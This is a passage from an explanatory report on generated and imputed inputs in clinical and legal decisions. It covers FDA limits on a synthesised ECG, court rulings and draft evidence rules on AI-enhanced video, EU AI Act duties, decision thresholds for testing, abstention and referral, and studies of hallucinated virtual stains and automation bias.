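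The clearance documents (FDA, 2025) describe the synthesised ECG as "similar, but not identical" to a standard one. They allow a doctor to use it only to assess a normal heart rhythm and six named irregularities, such as atrial fibrillation and extra beats. They exclude heart attacks (infarction), reduced blood flow to the heart (ischaemia), dangerous rhythms from the lower chambers and all other conditions. The synthesised ECG supplements a standard 12-lead ECG but does not replace it.

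The supporting evidence was also limited to rhythm. The main study included 127 patients and compared synthesised with standard ECGs for interpreting non-life-threatening rhythms. A second study, with 45 patients, tested whether the results held when the device was slightly out of position. FDA's public summary reports that both studies met their goals but gives no accuracy figures. The trial linked to the clearance in the 510k Database has no results on the public register either, so outsiders cannot tell how close the synthesised leads were to the real ones.

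### Why the restriction follows the task

The permitted rhythms depend largely on the timing of heartbeats, which the device measures directly. If the gaps between beats are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7 seconds in the measured leads, a weighted sum of those leads will normally show the same irregular gaps. Errors in the weights change the height of the waves much more than their timing.

Diagnosing a heart attack depends more on the size and shape of the waves in particular leads. Doctors often look for a rise of about 0.1 millivolts in part of the signal. If a synthesised lead read that part 0.05 millivolts too low, the rhythm would look the same but half of the rise would disappear.

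A standard ECG contains eight independent signals, because four of the 12 leads can be calculated from two others. Three measured signals cannot determine all eight. The missing information comes from weights based on how the patient's leads were related in an earlier recording, and a heart attack may change that relationship. The synthesised ECG could then be least accurate for patients having a heart attack, when accuracy is most important.

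This does not explain every exclusion, since some dangerous rhythms would probably also be visible in the three measured leads. But missing one could be fatal, and the studies did not test the software on them. A restriction therefore has to account for the possible harm and the available evidence as well as what the device measures. HeartBeam plans to seek separate permission for heart attack detection, which would require evidence for that task.

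The restriction applies to how HeartBeam markets the software. US law generally lets doctors use a device for purposes that FDA has not cleared, so a doctor could still look for signs of a heart attack in the synthesised leads. A hospital's automatic ECG program could do the same if the file looked like a standard ECG. The permitted uses should therefore be machine-readable, so that such a program can reject the file.

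### AI-enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

Courts face a similar question when a party offers an enhanced recording as evidence. In *State of Washington v. Puloka*, prosecutors charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting. A bystander's ten-second smartphone video was already in evidence, but the defence also wanted to show the jury an AI-enhanced version.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the defence's expert argued that the original video had low resolution, motion blur and blocky edges. He had used Topaz Labs software to increase the resolution and sharpen the objects, then processed the video further with an Adobe program. The defence had a reasonable case for showing jurors the result, because a clearer video might have helped them follow a fast event and they could have compared it with the original.

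The prosecution's expert objected that the software had added information, removed artefacts and changed shapes and colours. The enhanced video had 16 times as many pixels, so 15 of every 16 had no counterpart in the original frame. Neighbouring frames can supply some real detail, but the software fills in the rest using what it learned from other videos.

The judge excluded the enhanced video in 2024. Washington courts use the *Frye* test, under which a new scientific method must have general acceptance among the relevant specialists. The judge decided that the relevant specialists were forensic video analysts, who had not peer-reviewed or accepted the software and could not reproduce its results. The defence offered no publications or appeal rulings supporting such evidence. Its own expert did not know which videos the developers had used to train the software or whether it used generative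 AI.

The judge also found the video unreliable under the state's rule on expert evidence, because it showed the software's estimate of the scene and not necessarily what happened. Another rule allows a judge to exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. The judge applied this rule partly because arguments about the software could have become a long trial within the trial.

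This was a ruling by one trial court, so it does not bind other courts or rule out every kind of enhancement. A future defence team would have a stronger case if it recorded the software's version and settings, tested the software on blurred copies of sharp videos, and kept the sharp originals for comparison. Such tests would not help with the generated faces from the Minneapolis shooting, because the mask hid the real face.

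### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

Rule 702 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. A party might avoid this requirement by presenting an AI system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to prevent this.

Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft covering "machine-generated" evidence. The Justice Department voted against it, arguing that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence. The American Association for Justice objected that the draft could make it harder to use surveillance footage and location data, which courts routinely accept.

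The rule is not in force. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) announced in May that the committee had revised the draft but would study it further before recommending any action. At the committee's expert panels in October, panellists had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from the results of ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

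The revised draft would cover a product of AI, such as an enhanced image, only when a party offers it without an expert and Rule 702 would cover the same material if a witness presented it. The defence in *Puloka* had an expert, so in federal court Rule 702 would have applied instead.

If the video were presented by someone who had only run the software, the answer would be less certain. The draft defines AI as a system that makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". Enhancement software predicts missing pixels, so it arguably fits. But the committee's examples, such as facial recognition, produce conclusions, and a party could argue that a video is just a recording. This argument seems weak when software has supplied most of the pixels, because the video contains an opinion about what a better camera would have recorded.

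Where the draft applies, it would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a judge could accept other proof in exceptional cases. The party offering the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice, but the draft does not specifically require it to hand over the original recording, the software version or the settings.

The draft also assumes that the party admits using AI. The committee has considered a separate rule, 901(c), for suspected deepfakes. Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* reports that in May the committee declined to publish that proposal for comment. Baker Botts suggests that the committee may have hesitated partly because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had encountered a deepfake challenge.

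### Why the census can use imputation

In *Utah v. Evans* (2002), the US Supreme Court accepted the Census Bureau's use of imputation in the 2000 census. The Bureau could not establish how many people lived at some addresses, or whether anyone lived there, so it filled each gap with information from a similar address nearby. This added about 1.2 million people to the national count, or 0.4% of the population, and moved one seat in the House of Representatives from Utah to North Carolina.

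Utah argued that federal law prohibited statistical sampling for this purpose and that the Constitution required an "actual Enumeration". The Court rejected both arguments. It distinguished choosing a sample to represent the population from trying to count everyone and then filling in the gaps. It also mattered to the Court that the Bureau had tried to reach every household, that imputation affected only a tiny share of the population, and that leaving out the imputed people would have made the count much less accurate.

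The total can be accurate even when many individual entries are wrong. Suppose the Bureau imputes the number of residents at 1,000 addresses, which have 2,500 residents in all, with a typical error of two people per address. If the errors are independent and average zero, the typical error in the total is 2 × √1,000, or about 63 people, which is about 2.5% of the residents.

Systematic errors do not cancel in this way. If households that fail to respond have 0.2 more people on average than the neighbours whose data the Bureau copies, the total for the 1,000 addresses will be about 200 people too low. The accuracy of the census method therefore also depends on why the data are missing.

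The enhanced video in *Puloka* concerned one shooting, so its errors could not cancel out across many cases. The same applies to a patient's generated scan.

### What US device rules require

FDA regulates manufacturers and their devices, so its requirements do not apply to each generated image as it moves through a hospital's records. In its letter to HeartBeam, FDA points out that device labelling must be truthful and not misleading. Manufacturers must also approve and document design changes, even those that do not need a new clearance. Since 2 February 2026, the quality rules governing this documentation have followed the international standard ISO 13485.

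FDA has also published non-binding guidance on AI devices. In a draft from January 2025, it recommended that manufacturers tell users how the device uses AI, what inputs it needs, how well it performed and what its known limitations are. In guidance finalised in December 2024, it explained how manufacturers can get advance approval for planned changes to an AI model. Two scans from the same product could therefore come from different versions of the model, so each file needs a version number.

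These documents contain no general requirement that a recovered input keep its source list, missingness pattern or uncertainty after it leaves the device. Imputed laboratory values may receive even less scrutiny. Software that analyses medical images or ECG signals normally counts as a device, but US law exempts some software that advises doctors if they can independently review the basis for its advice. A program that fills in a blood test before recommending a treatment might qualify for the exemption, depending on its purpose and on what the doctor can see.

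### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act contains separate duties for marking synthetic content and for high-risk systems. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. The main dates are now:

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect | 2 August 2026, with extra time for some systems already on the market |
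| Transparency and human oversight for listed high-risk uses, including some in policing and courts | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The marking duty falls on the company that provides the generator. It does not apply if the system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input. A program that removes noise from a scan may be exempt, but one that generates a contrast scan from a T1 scan probably is not. Reconstructions from sparse data are harder to classify. The Act does not specifically require a hospital to preserve the mark when it exports a scan or uses it for training.

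The high-risk duties will give users more information about a system as a whole. Providers will have to supply instructions that state its intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, and the system will have to keep logs. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its limitations and override its output. They must also be aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should cast doubt on it. These duties may not make oversight effective in practice.

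None of these duties specifically requires a recovered input to be accompanied by its missingness pattern or uncertainty. The marking duty covers only audio, images, video and text. A hospital could therefore receive a generated scan with a machine-readable mark alongside a table of blood results that does not distinguish imputed values from measured ones.

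## Choosing whether to act, measure, abstain or refer

A doctor who knows which inputs are generated, and how uncertain they are, can treat, withhold treatment, obtain the real measurement first or refer the case to a colleague. A decision-support system has similar options, including *abstention*, which means giving no answer. The best option depends on how serious each possible mistake would be, so two patients with equally uncertain inputs may need different decisions.

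### Where the treatment threshold comes from

The blood marker example used a treatment threshold of 10%, which can be derived from the benefits and harms of treatment. Suppose treatment is worth 9 units to a patient who would otherwise have the event, and costs 1 unit in side effects to a patient who would not. Withholding treatment counts as 0. If the patient's risk is p, the expected gain from treating is

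9p − 1 × (1 − p) = 10p − 1

This is positive when p is above 10%. In general, if the benefit is B and the harm is H,

threshold = H / (B + H)

If treatment were worth only 4 units, the threshold would be 1/5, or 20%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm, so the size of the unit does not matter. That ratio is a value judgement, and patients may reasonably disagree about it.

### What measuring the marker is worth

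In the example, the unmeasured marker has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The risk is 5% for patients whose marker is 4 or below and 60% for those above 4. The average gain from treatment is 10 × 0.05 − 1 = −0.5 for patients at 4 or below and 10 × 0.60 − 1 = 5 for those above 4.

| Policy | Who gets treatment | Expected gain per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the plug-in prediction (5%) | Nobody | 0 |
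| Act on the averaged prediction (13.7%) | Everybody | 0.37 |
| Measure the marker first | The 15.9% above 4 | 0.79, before the cost of the test |

The *value of measuring* is the gain from measuring first minus the gain from the best decision without the measurement:

value of measuring = 0.79 − 0.37 = 0.42

The test is therefore worthwhile if its total burden in money, discomfort and delay is less than 0.42 units. The whole gain comes from the 84.1% of patients at 4 or below, who avoid a treatment that would have left them worse off by 0.5 units on average. A hospital that compared measuring with the plug-in policy would credit the test with a gain of 0.79 units, but it could get 0.37 of that without the test by averaging over the possible values.

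Imputation cannot provide the 0.42. If doctors treated only the patients whose randomly drawn marker value was above 4, they would treat 15.9% of the group regardless of who needed it. The expected gain would be 0.06, which is worse than treating everybody.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor reason to measure

Suppose that, in another group, the missing marker has a mean of 1 and the same standard deviation of 1. Only about 0.13% of these patients are above 4, so the averaged risk is 5.1% and the best decision without a test is to withhold treatment. Measuring would gain 5 units for each of the few patients above 4, or about 0.007 per patient tested. The imputation is equally uncertain in both groups, but the value of measuring is about 60 times smaller in this one.

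Measuring a less uncertain input can also be more valuable. If the marker has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of only 0.2, half the patients are above 4 and the value of measuring is 0.25. A rule that sent every case with a standard deviation above 0.5 for review would include the group with a mean of 1 but not this one.

A better test is to ask how often the best decision changes across the plausible values of the missing input:

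1. Find the best decision using the averaged prediction.
2. Draw plausible values of the missing input, given everything known about the patient.
3. For each draw, find the decision that would be best if it were the measured value.
4. Count how often that decision differs from the first one.

The decision changes for 84% of the draws in the first group, 0.13% in the second and 50% in the third. The value of measuring in each group is this share multiplied by the average gain when the decision changes. For the first group, that is 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42. The gain has to be included because a rare change can still matter if the stakes are high. With 200 draws in the second group, there is a 76% chance that none would show the change.

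*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) defines the *same-decision probability* as the share of cases in which a decision would stay the same after further readings. It shows that the distance from a threshold is an unreliable substitute for this measure. In one example, with a threshold of 50%, a decision based on a probability of 77.5% had a 22% chance of changing. In another, a decision based on a probability of 59.9% had no chance of changing, because the remaining sensors were too weak to reverse it.

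Their examples also show why it is not enough to count how often new measurements would change a decision. In one, the threshold for deciding that there was an intrusion was 55%, and two sensor readings put the probability at 60%. Reading the other two sensors had a 47% chance of reversing the decision. But in about half of those reversals, the probability would fall only to 54.7%, so changing the decision would gain almost nothing.

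The same reasoning applies to uncertainty about the risk itself. Riley argues in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that each patient's risk estimate should be reported with its uncertainty. Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the treatment threshold. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size* gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. An interval from 30% to 95% may be acceptable because every value in it supports treatment, but the narrower interval from 5% to 30% may not be, because it includes values on both sides of the threshold.

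### When to test, and which test to choose

In the marker example, the best policy depends on q, the share of patients whose marker is above 4. Withholding treatment gains 0, treating everybody gains 5.5q − 0.5, and measuring first gains 5q minus the cost of the test. If the test costs 0.1, measuring is best when q is between 2% and 80%, which corresponds to an average risk between 6.1% and 49%.

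*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two limits on the probability of disease that apply to diagnostic tests in general. Doctors should withhold treatment below the *testing threshold*, treat without further testing above the *test-treatment threshold*, and test in between. A more expensive or less accurate test narrows the range in which they should test.

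These thresholds can be wrong if the calculation treats a continuous result as simply positive or negative. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that this leads to too little testing. The best cut-off depends on the patient's risk before the test, since a low-risk patient should need a more extreme result to justify treatment. A fixed cut-off doesn't adjust for this, so the test looks less useful than it is.

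Valuing tests one at a time can also understate what they are worth together. Suppose two independent tests are each positive for half of patients. Patients with two positive results have a 16% risk and everyone else has a 2% risk. The average risk is 5.5%, and one positive result raises it to only 9%, which is still below the 10% threshold for treatment, so each test alone has a value of 0. Together they identify the quarter of patients who gain 0.6 from treatment, so the pair is worth 0.15.

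*Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), a study of software repair, warns of this problem with one-step rules. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013) explains that looking further ahead takes a lot of computation because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests.

### Systems that choose which inputs to obtain

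Researchers call the automated version of this choice *active feature acquisition*. A system starts with the inputs it has, selects another to obtain, updates its prediction and repeats until it chooses to stop or runs out of budget. *AFABench* (2025), which describes itself as the first benchmark for such systems, tests whether planning several steps ahead is worth the extra computation compared with one-step rules.

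*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) trains a system to imitate a ranking of the available inputs by their effect on the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability. For patients with glioma, it uses these costs:

| Input | Cost |
|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0 |
| Written reports | 2 |
| Histology (tissue under a microscope) | 2 |
| Gene mutations | 3 |
| MicroRNA, DNA methylation or gene copy number | 4 each |

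A complete set of glioma inputs costs 19. In a separate evaluation on hospital data, every feature costs 1 and the system can acquire 5, 10 or 15 per patient. Researchers can use these costs to compare systems' error rates at the same total cost, but not to determine whether a medical test is worth doing. The glioma costs reflect how hard each input is to obtain, and a hospital would have to express the harm of a wrong diagnosis in the same units to compare the two. A system with a fixed budget could also acquire features for a patient whose treatment no result would change.

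*Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) comes closer to the calculation in the marker example, because its method rewards accurate diagnosis and penalizes each measurement. But diagnostic accuracy is only a proxy for the value of measuring, since a test that distinguishes two diseases with the same treatment improves accuracy without improving the treatment decision.

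Past records are also a weak basis for learning what to measure. *Learning-To-Measure* (2025) describes a system that learns from incomplete records, but its method assumes that values are missing at random and that the records contain enough different combinations of tests. If doctors never ordered a particular scan for low-risk patients, the records cannot show how useful the scan would have been for those patients.

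### When the reason for the gap is unknown

If doctors skip the marker test for patients who look well, nobody knows how much lower the unmeasured values are. Manski (2022) argues in *Inference with Imputed Data* that this problem has no general remedy, because the conclusions depend on which assumptions are credible in each setting.

With no assumption about q, the average risk among the unmeasured patients could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. (This still assumes that a given marker value carries the same risk whether or not someone measured it.) These limits lie on both sides of the 10% threshold, so they do not settle the decision. Analysts can narrow them by assuming a range of differences between measured and unmeasured patients:

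| Average marker in unmeasured patients | Average risk | Best decision without measuring | Value of measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, the same as in measured patients | 13.7% | Treat | 0.42 |
| 2.5 | 8.7% | Withhold | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 6.3% | Withhold | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 5.3% | Withhold | 0.03 |

The best treatment decision changes once the unmeasured patients' average is about 0.34 below the measured patients' average, and no test on hidden values could rule out a difference of that size. The case for measuring is more robust. If the test costs 0.1, measuring is the best option in each of the first three rows, so the hospital can recommend it without knowing which of those rows is right.

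### When measurement is impossible or too slow

If nobody can obtain the measurement, the choice is between the remaining actions. The decision should then be based on the averaged prediction if the assumptions behind it are credible, which means treating in the original marker example. A different test may recover part of the measurement's value. An examination that could tell whether the marker was above 4 with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would be worth 0.18.

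If the assumptions are in doubt, a doctor can compare how much worse each choice could be than the best policy. Treating everybody is at most 0.5 units per patient worse, which happens if no unmeasured patient is above 4. Withholding treatment could be 5 units worse, which happens if all of them are above 4. A doctor who wanted to limit the largest possible shortfall would treat. This method is a last resort because it doesn't account for how plausible the two extremes are.

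Delay reduces the value of measuring by making treatment less effective. If waiting for the marker result removes a share d of the benefit of treatment, measuring first yields

0.159 × (0.60 × 9 × (1 − d) − 0.40) ≈ 0.79 − 0.86d

This equals the 0.37 from treating immediately when d is about 0.49. If the test were free, it would be worth waiting for unless the delay destroyed about half of the benefit, as it might in an emergency. In that case, the doctor could start treatment, take the blood sample at the same time and stop if the marker turned out to be 4 or below. This works only if the treatment is reversible and most of its harm comes from continuing it.

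### Choosing for the worst case

The rules so far maximise the average result. A more cautious rule uses a conformal set, a list of possible answers that includes the true one with a guaranteed average coverage. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, propose choosing the action with the best worst case over that set:

best action = the a that maximises the minimum of u(a, y) over all y in the set C(x)

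Here u(a, y) is the utility of action a if the true condition is y. If the set covers the truth with probability 1 − α, the utility will be at least the stated worst case with that probability. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is best when α is below 0.5, the decision maker knows nothing about the patient beyond the set, and the aim is to maximise *value at risk*, the level of utility that the result will reach with probability 1 − α. Calibrated probabilities are the right input for maximising average utility instead.

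They tested the rule on chest X-rays with these utilities, which they drew up with the help of AI:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If the set contains "normal" and "pneumonia", the worst results of the four actions are 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the rule selects more tests. It does so even if "normal" has a probability of 90%, when taking no action has an average utility of 9 and testing only 4.3.

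The rule that maximised average utility made the serious mistake of taking no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. The worst-case rule, with α at 2%, reduced this to below 10% while lowering average utility by less than 5%. But the classifier was part of the problem. With these utilities, taking no action can beat more tests only if the probability of "normal" is above 54%, so the calibrated model must have given "normal" a probability above 54% in most COVID-19 cases.

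### What the worst-case rule leaves out

The rule ignores everything outside the set. If the set contains only "normal", it takes no action, however disastrous that would be for the few patients with pneumonia. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, add a penalty for this. For an action whose largest loss is L_in inside the set and L_out outside it, the worst possible expected loss is

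L_in + α × max(L_out − L_in, 0)

They repeated the X-ray experiment with losses ten times as large for severe mistakes, such as leaving pneumonia untreated. Suppose the set contains only "normal". Taking no action has a loss of 0 inside the set and 100 outside it, while testing has a loss of 6 inside and at most 3 outside. The formula gives 100α for no action and 6 for testing, so testing is the better choice when α is above 6%.

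With the larger losses, Kiyani and colleagues' rule did much worse as α grew. Wang and Dobriban's method remained stable and almost eliminated the most serious mistakes, and its average loss nearly matched that of the rule that minimises expected loss. With the original losses, minimising expected loss gave the lowest average loss but many more critical mistakes.

A guarantee that holds on average can also mask a high failure rate for one action. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have surgery and 950 take tablets. If the result falls below the promised level for 20 surgical patients and 30 of the others, the overall failure rate is 5%, but the rate for surgery is 40%. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the guarantee to hold separately for each action. In the paper's tests, this led to far fewer failures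 for individual actions than standard conformal methods, while utility remained competitive.

For the same reason, a worst-case rule needs a set calibrated for the patient's missingness pattern.

Hospital records show how a patient fared under the treatment given but not under the alternatives. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore calibrates its prediction sets only on past patients who received the treatment the new rule would choose. It gives more weight to those who were less likely to receive it, so a patient with a 25% chance counts as four patients.

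### Expected value against the worst case

Supporters of the worst-case rule argue that some failures are unacceptable even if rare, and that a model's probabilities may be too unreliable to average over. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the case for expected loss, noting that a conformal set does not show which of its members is most likely and so discards information a decision maker could use. They accept that the worst-case rule suits some conservative decision makers but doubt that it suits every use.

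In the marker example, there are two outcomes, event or no event. Suppose the loss is 10 units for an untreated event, 1 for a treated event and 1 for treatment without an event. These losses give the same 10% threshold as before. A set with coverage of 1 − α among similar patients must include "event" whenever their risk is above α, and the worst-case rule then treats them. The rule's treatment threshold is therefore α. At 90% coverage, this happens to match the loss-based threshold. At 99% coverage, the rule would treat a patient with a 2% risk, although the expected loss would be 0.8 units higher than if treatment were withheld.

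The worst-case rule also depends on how people score the outcomes. Under the original scoring, treatment gains 9 or loses 1, and withholding it always counts as 0. The worst result is then −1 for treating and 0 for withholding, so the rule would withhold treatment from everyone whose set contains both outcomes. The expected-value decision is the same under either scoring, because it depends only on the difference in expected value between the actions.

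Expected loss is the better starting point for most decisions with a recovered input, if the probabilities are calibrated for patients missing the same data and the losses assigned to severe mistakes are realistic. Wang and Dobriban's second test supports this, since raising those losses removed much of the apparent advantage of ignoring the probabilities. A worst-case rule makes more sense when the probabilities are known to be unreliable but the set's coverage has passed a check in similar patients.

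### When a system should give no answer

The standard rule for abstention comes from C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs c. The system should answer only if the probability of its most likely answer is above 1 − c. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the equivalent form:

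abstain if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

If the penalty for abstaining, c, is 0.2, the system abstains when p is between 20% and 80%. If c is above 0.5, guessing always has a lower expected penalty than abstaining. The penalty can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), so a hospital could raise it in an emergency.

When the two errors have different losses, the range of risks for which the system should abstain is no longer symmetrical. In the marker example, withholding treatment has an expected loss of 9p compared with a perfect decision, and treating has an expected loss of 1 − p. The system should abstain when both are above c. If c is 0.5, it should abstain for risks between 5.6% and 50%. The averaged prediction of 13.7% falls in that range, but the plug-in prediction of 5% does not. A system that used the plug-in prediction would therefore withhold treatment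 from these patients when it should abstain.

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are right. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody knows them exactly in practice, and describes an alternative that minimises cost while keeping the share of abstentions below a set limit.

### When to refer a case to a person

Abstention is useful only if something better happens next. *Deferral* means passing the case to a person, and it is worthwhile when

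person's expected loss + cost of the review < system's expected loss

Both losses are for cases like this one, not averages over all cases. The gain from referral depends on what the person receiving the case can find out. In the marker example, the system's expected loss is 0.86 if it treats everyone. A doctor who sees only the same record can do no better than the averaged prediction, so a referral would only add the cost of the doctor's time. A doctor who can examine the patient, with the 80% accuracy assumed above, reduces the loss to 0.69. A doctor who can order the marker test reduces it to 0.44, before counting the cost of the test.

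Hullman and colleagues note that a model's probability can be well calibrated for everything in the record and still be wrong for patients who share a feature that only the doctor observes, such as their manner during a consultation. The system cannot detect this error from the record alone, so a hospital has to estimate the doctor's expected loss from past decisions on similar cases.

Some systems combine deferral with measurement. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), the system can both choose between experts and acquire extra information. This reflects practice better than a simple choice between machine and doctor, because a specialist may need a particular scan before the referral is useful.

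### How limited review time changes the threshold

Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients a day and each review takes doctors' time worth 0.05 units. Review would gain 0.42 units for each of 10 patients, 0.18 for each of another 30 and 0.007 for each of the other 60. The first 40 are worth reviewing because their gains exceed 0.05. If the doctors have time for only 20 reviews, they should review all 10 patients in the first group and 10 from the second. Another patient would then have to gain more than 0.18 to replace one of those 20. If reviews differ in length, the hospital should rank patients by gain per minute of review.

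The effective loss from a referral therefore rises with the workload. If a heavier workload raised the loss from abstaining in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.7, the system would abstain only for risks between 7.8% and 30% and would have to decide the other cases itself.

A fixed referral threshold cannot adjust to how busy the reviewers are. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models the reviewers as a queue, in which each new case delays those behind it, and includes a penalty for waiting as well as for review. The same patient might merit referral when the queue is short but not when it is long. When the queue is too long to justify referral, the system should take the best action under the averaged prediction.

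## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Referring a case to a person helps only if that person can find errors the system missed. A doctor who reviews a recovered input usually has no real image to compare it with. Research on virtual tissue staining shows that even specialists can find it hard to spot such errors.

### False stains that pathologists accepted

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, describe AQuA, a program that looks for bad virtual stains without needing the chemical stain. It works in four steps:

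1. The staining network under test turns a microscope image of unstained tissue into a stained one.
2. A second network turns the stained image back into an unstained one.
3. A fixed, well-trained network stains that image again, and the cycle repeats until there are five images of each kind.
4. Several classifiers examine the whole sequence, and AQuA accepts or rejects the first stain according to their average score.

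Errors in the first stain tend to build up over the cycles, which makes them easier to detect. The classifiers did worse when the researchers removed the cycles.

The classifiers needed examples of bad stains to learn from. Huang and colleagues saved copies of the staining network throughout its training. They labelled every image from the early copies as bad and every image from the late copies as good, and left out copies near the boundary.

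AQuA classified 99.8% of the kidney test images correctly. The paper gives two sizes for this test set, about 2,100 images and 988. The smaller number fits the described method, in which 13 copies of the network each stained the same 76 areas of tissue from three patients. Accuracy on lung tissue was 97.8%, and all the test images came from one patient.

Three pathologists judged 200 kidney images and 200 lung images without seeing the chemical stains. Half of the images came from early copies of the network. The comparison with AQuA covers only the images on which all three pathologists agreed (127 kidney and 99 lung), and AQuA sorted all of these correctly. The pathologists accepted 98.5% of the good kidney images and 98.3% of the good lung images, but they also accepted some of the bad ones because those looked like well-stained tissue.

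Huang and colleagues call these errors "realistic hallucinations", but most of the examples they show are omissions. Cell nuclei that were visible in the chemical stain were faint or absent in the virtual one. In a lung transplant patient, a poorly trained network left out many of the immune cells that indicated organ rejection, so a pathologist could have concluded there was no rejection.

The pathologists disagreed with one another about 73 of the 200 kidney images and 101 of the 200 lung images, so their judgement of stain quality was unreliable. AQuA also had an advantage over them because it received the original image of the unstained tissue, while they scored only the virtual stain.

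### Why undertrained networks are an imperfect test

A hospital would use a finished network, not an early copy. In the transplant study by Li and colleagues, virtual stains from a finished network led to the same verdict as chemical stains in most cases. Compared with an early copy, a finished network is likely to make rarer and more local errors, such as a few missing cells in an otherwise accurate image.

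AQuA's 99.8% accuracy does not show that it can find such errors, because each image was labelled according to the network that produced it. An image from a late copy of the network counted as good even if it contained a false cell. AQuA accepted one lung image, made up almost entirely of red blood cells, that the pathologists rejected. Its answer matched the label and so counted as correct, although the researchers attribute it to a shortage of similar images in the training data.

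The cycles may also work less well on a finished network. If the same network makes the first stain and all the later ones, it could repeat a mistake each time and leave no inconsistency to detect. To test this, pathologists would need to compare the finished network's images with chemical stains and mark each error.

Huang and colleagues also tested AQuA on some other kinds of failure. Networks trained on only 66 pairs of images made different errors from the early copies, and AQuA rejected every image they produced. It was less accurate on chemically stained slides from 49 outside sites. After further training on ten well-stained slides, it sorted 87.6% of the images from those sites correctly.

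False alarms could also be common if bad stains were rare. The lung results imply that AQuA missed about 0.5% of the bad images and rejected about 3.6% of the good ones. If 1% of 10,000 images were bad, it would reject about 100 bad images and 350 good ones, so fewer than a quarter of its rejections would be correct. At the error rates implied by the kidney results, about five in six would be correct, but that estimate is based on very few errors.

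AQuA may be better suited to detecting when a whole network has failed, for example after a hospital replaces a microscope. When the researchers averaged its scores over images from the same network, two images per network were enough to separate five good networks from five bad ones.

### How readers respond to wrong advice

In most experiments on human review, the reader has the real image, rather than an imputed or generated one, and the software gives an opinion about it. These experiments measure automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output.

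In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Some of the estimates were deliberately wrong. A language model wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them and set the correct answers.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with real mammograms. The 27 radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* reports a similar comparison for clinicians diagnosing autism.

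| Readers | Correct answers with correct advice | Correct answers with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cases, residents in years 1–3 | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Breast cases, residents in years 4–5 | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Autism diagnosis, all clinicians | 62.5% | 40.0% |

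In the breast cases that were cancer, junior residents chose the right next step, such as a biopsy, 48% of the time when the AI estimate was wrong, compared with 92% when it was right. Senior residents' choices hardly changed, but they were reading descriptions of findings that someone else had identified. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study had to interpret the images themselves, and their accuracy fell by almost 37 percentage points when the AI was wrong.

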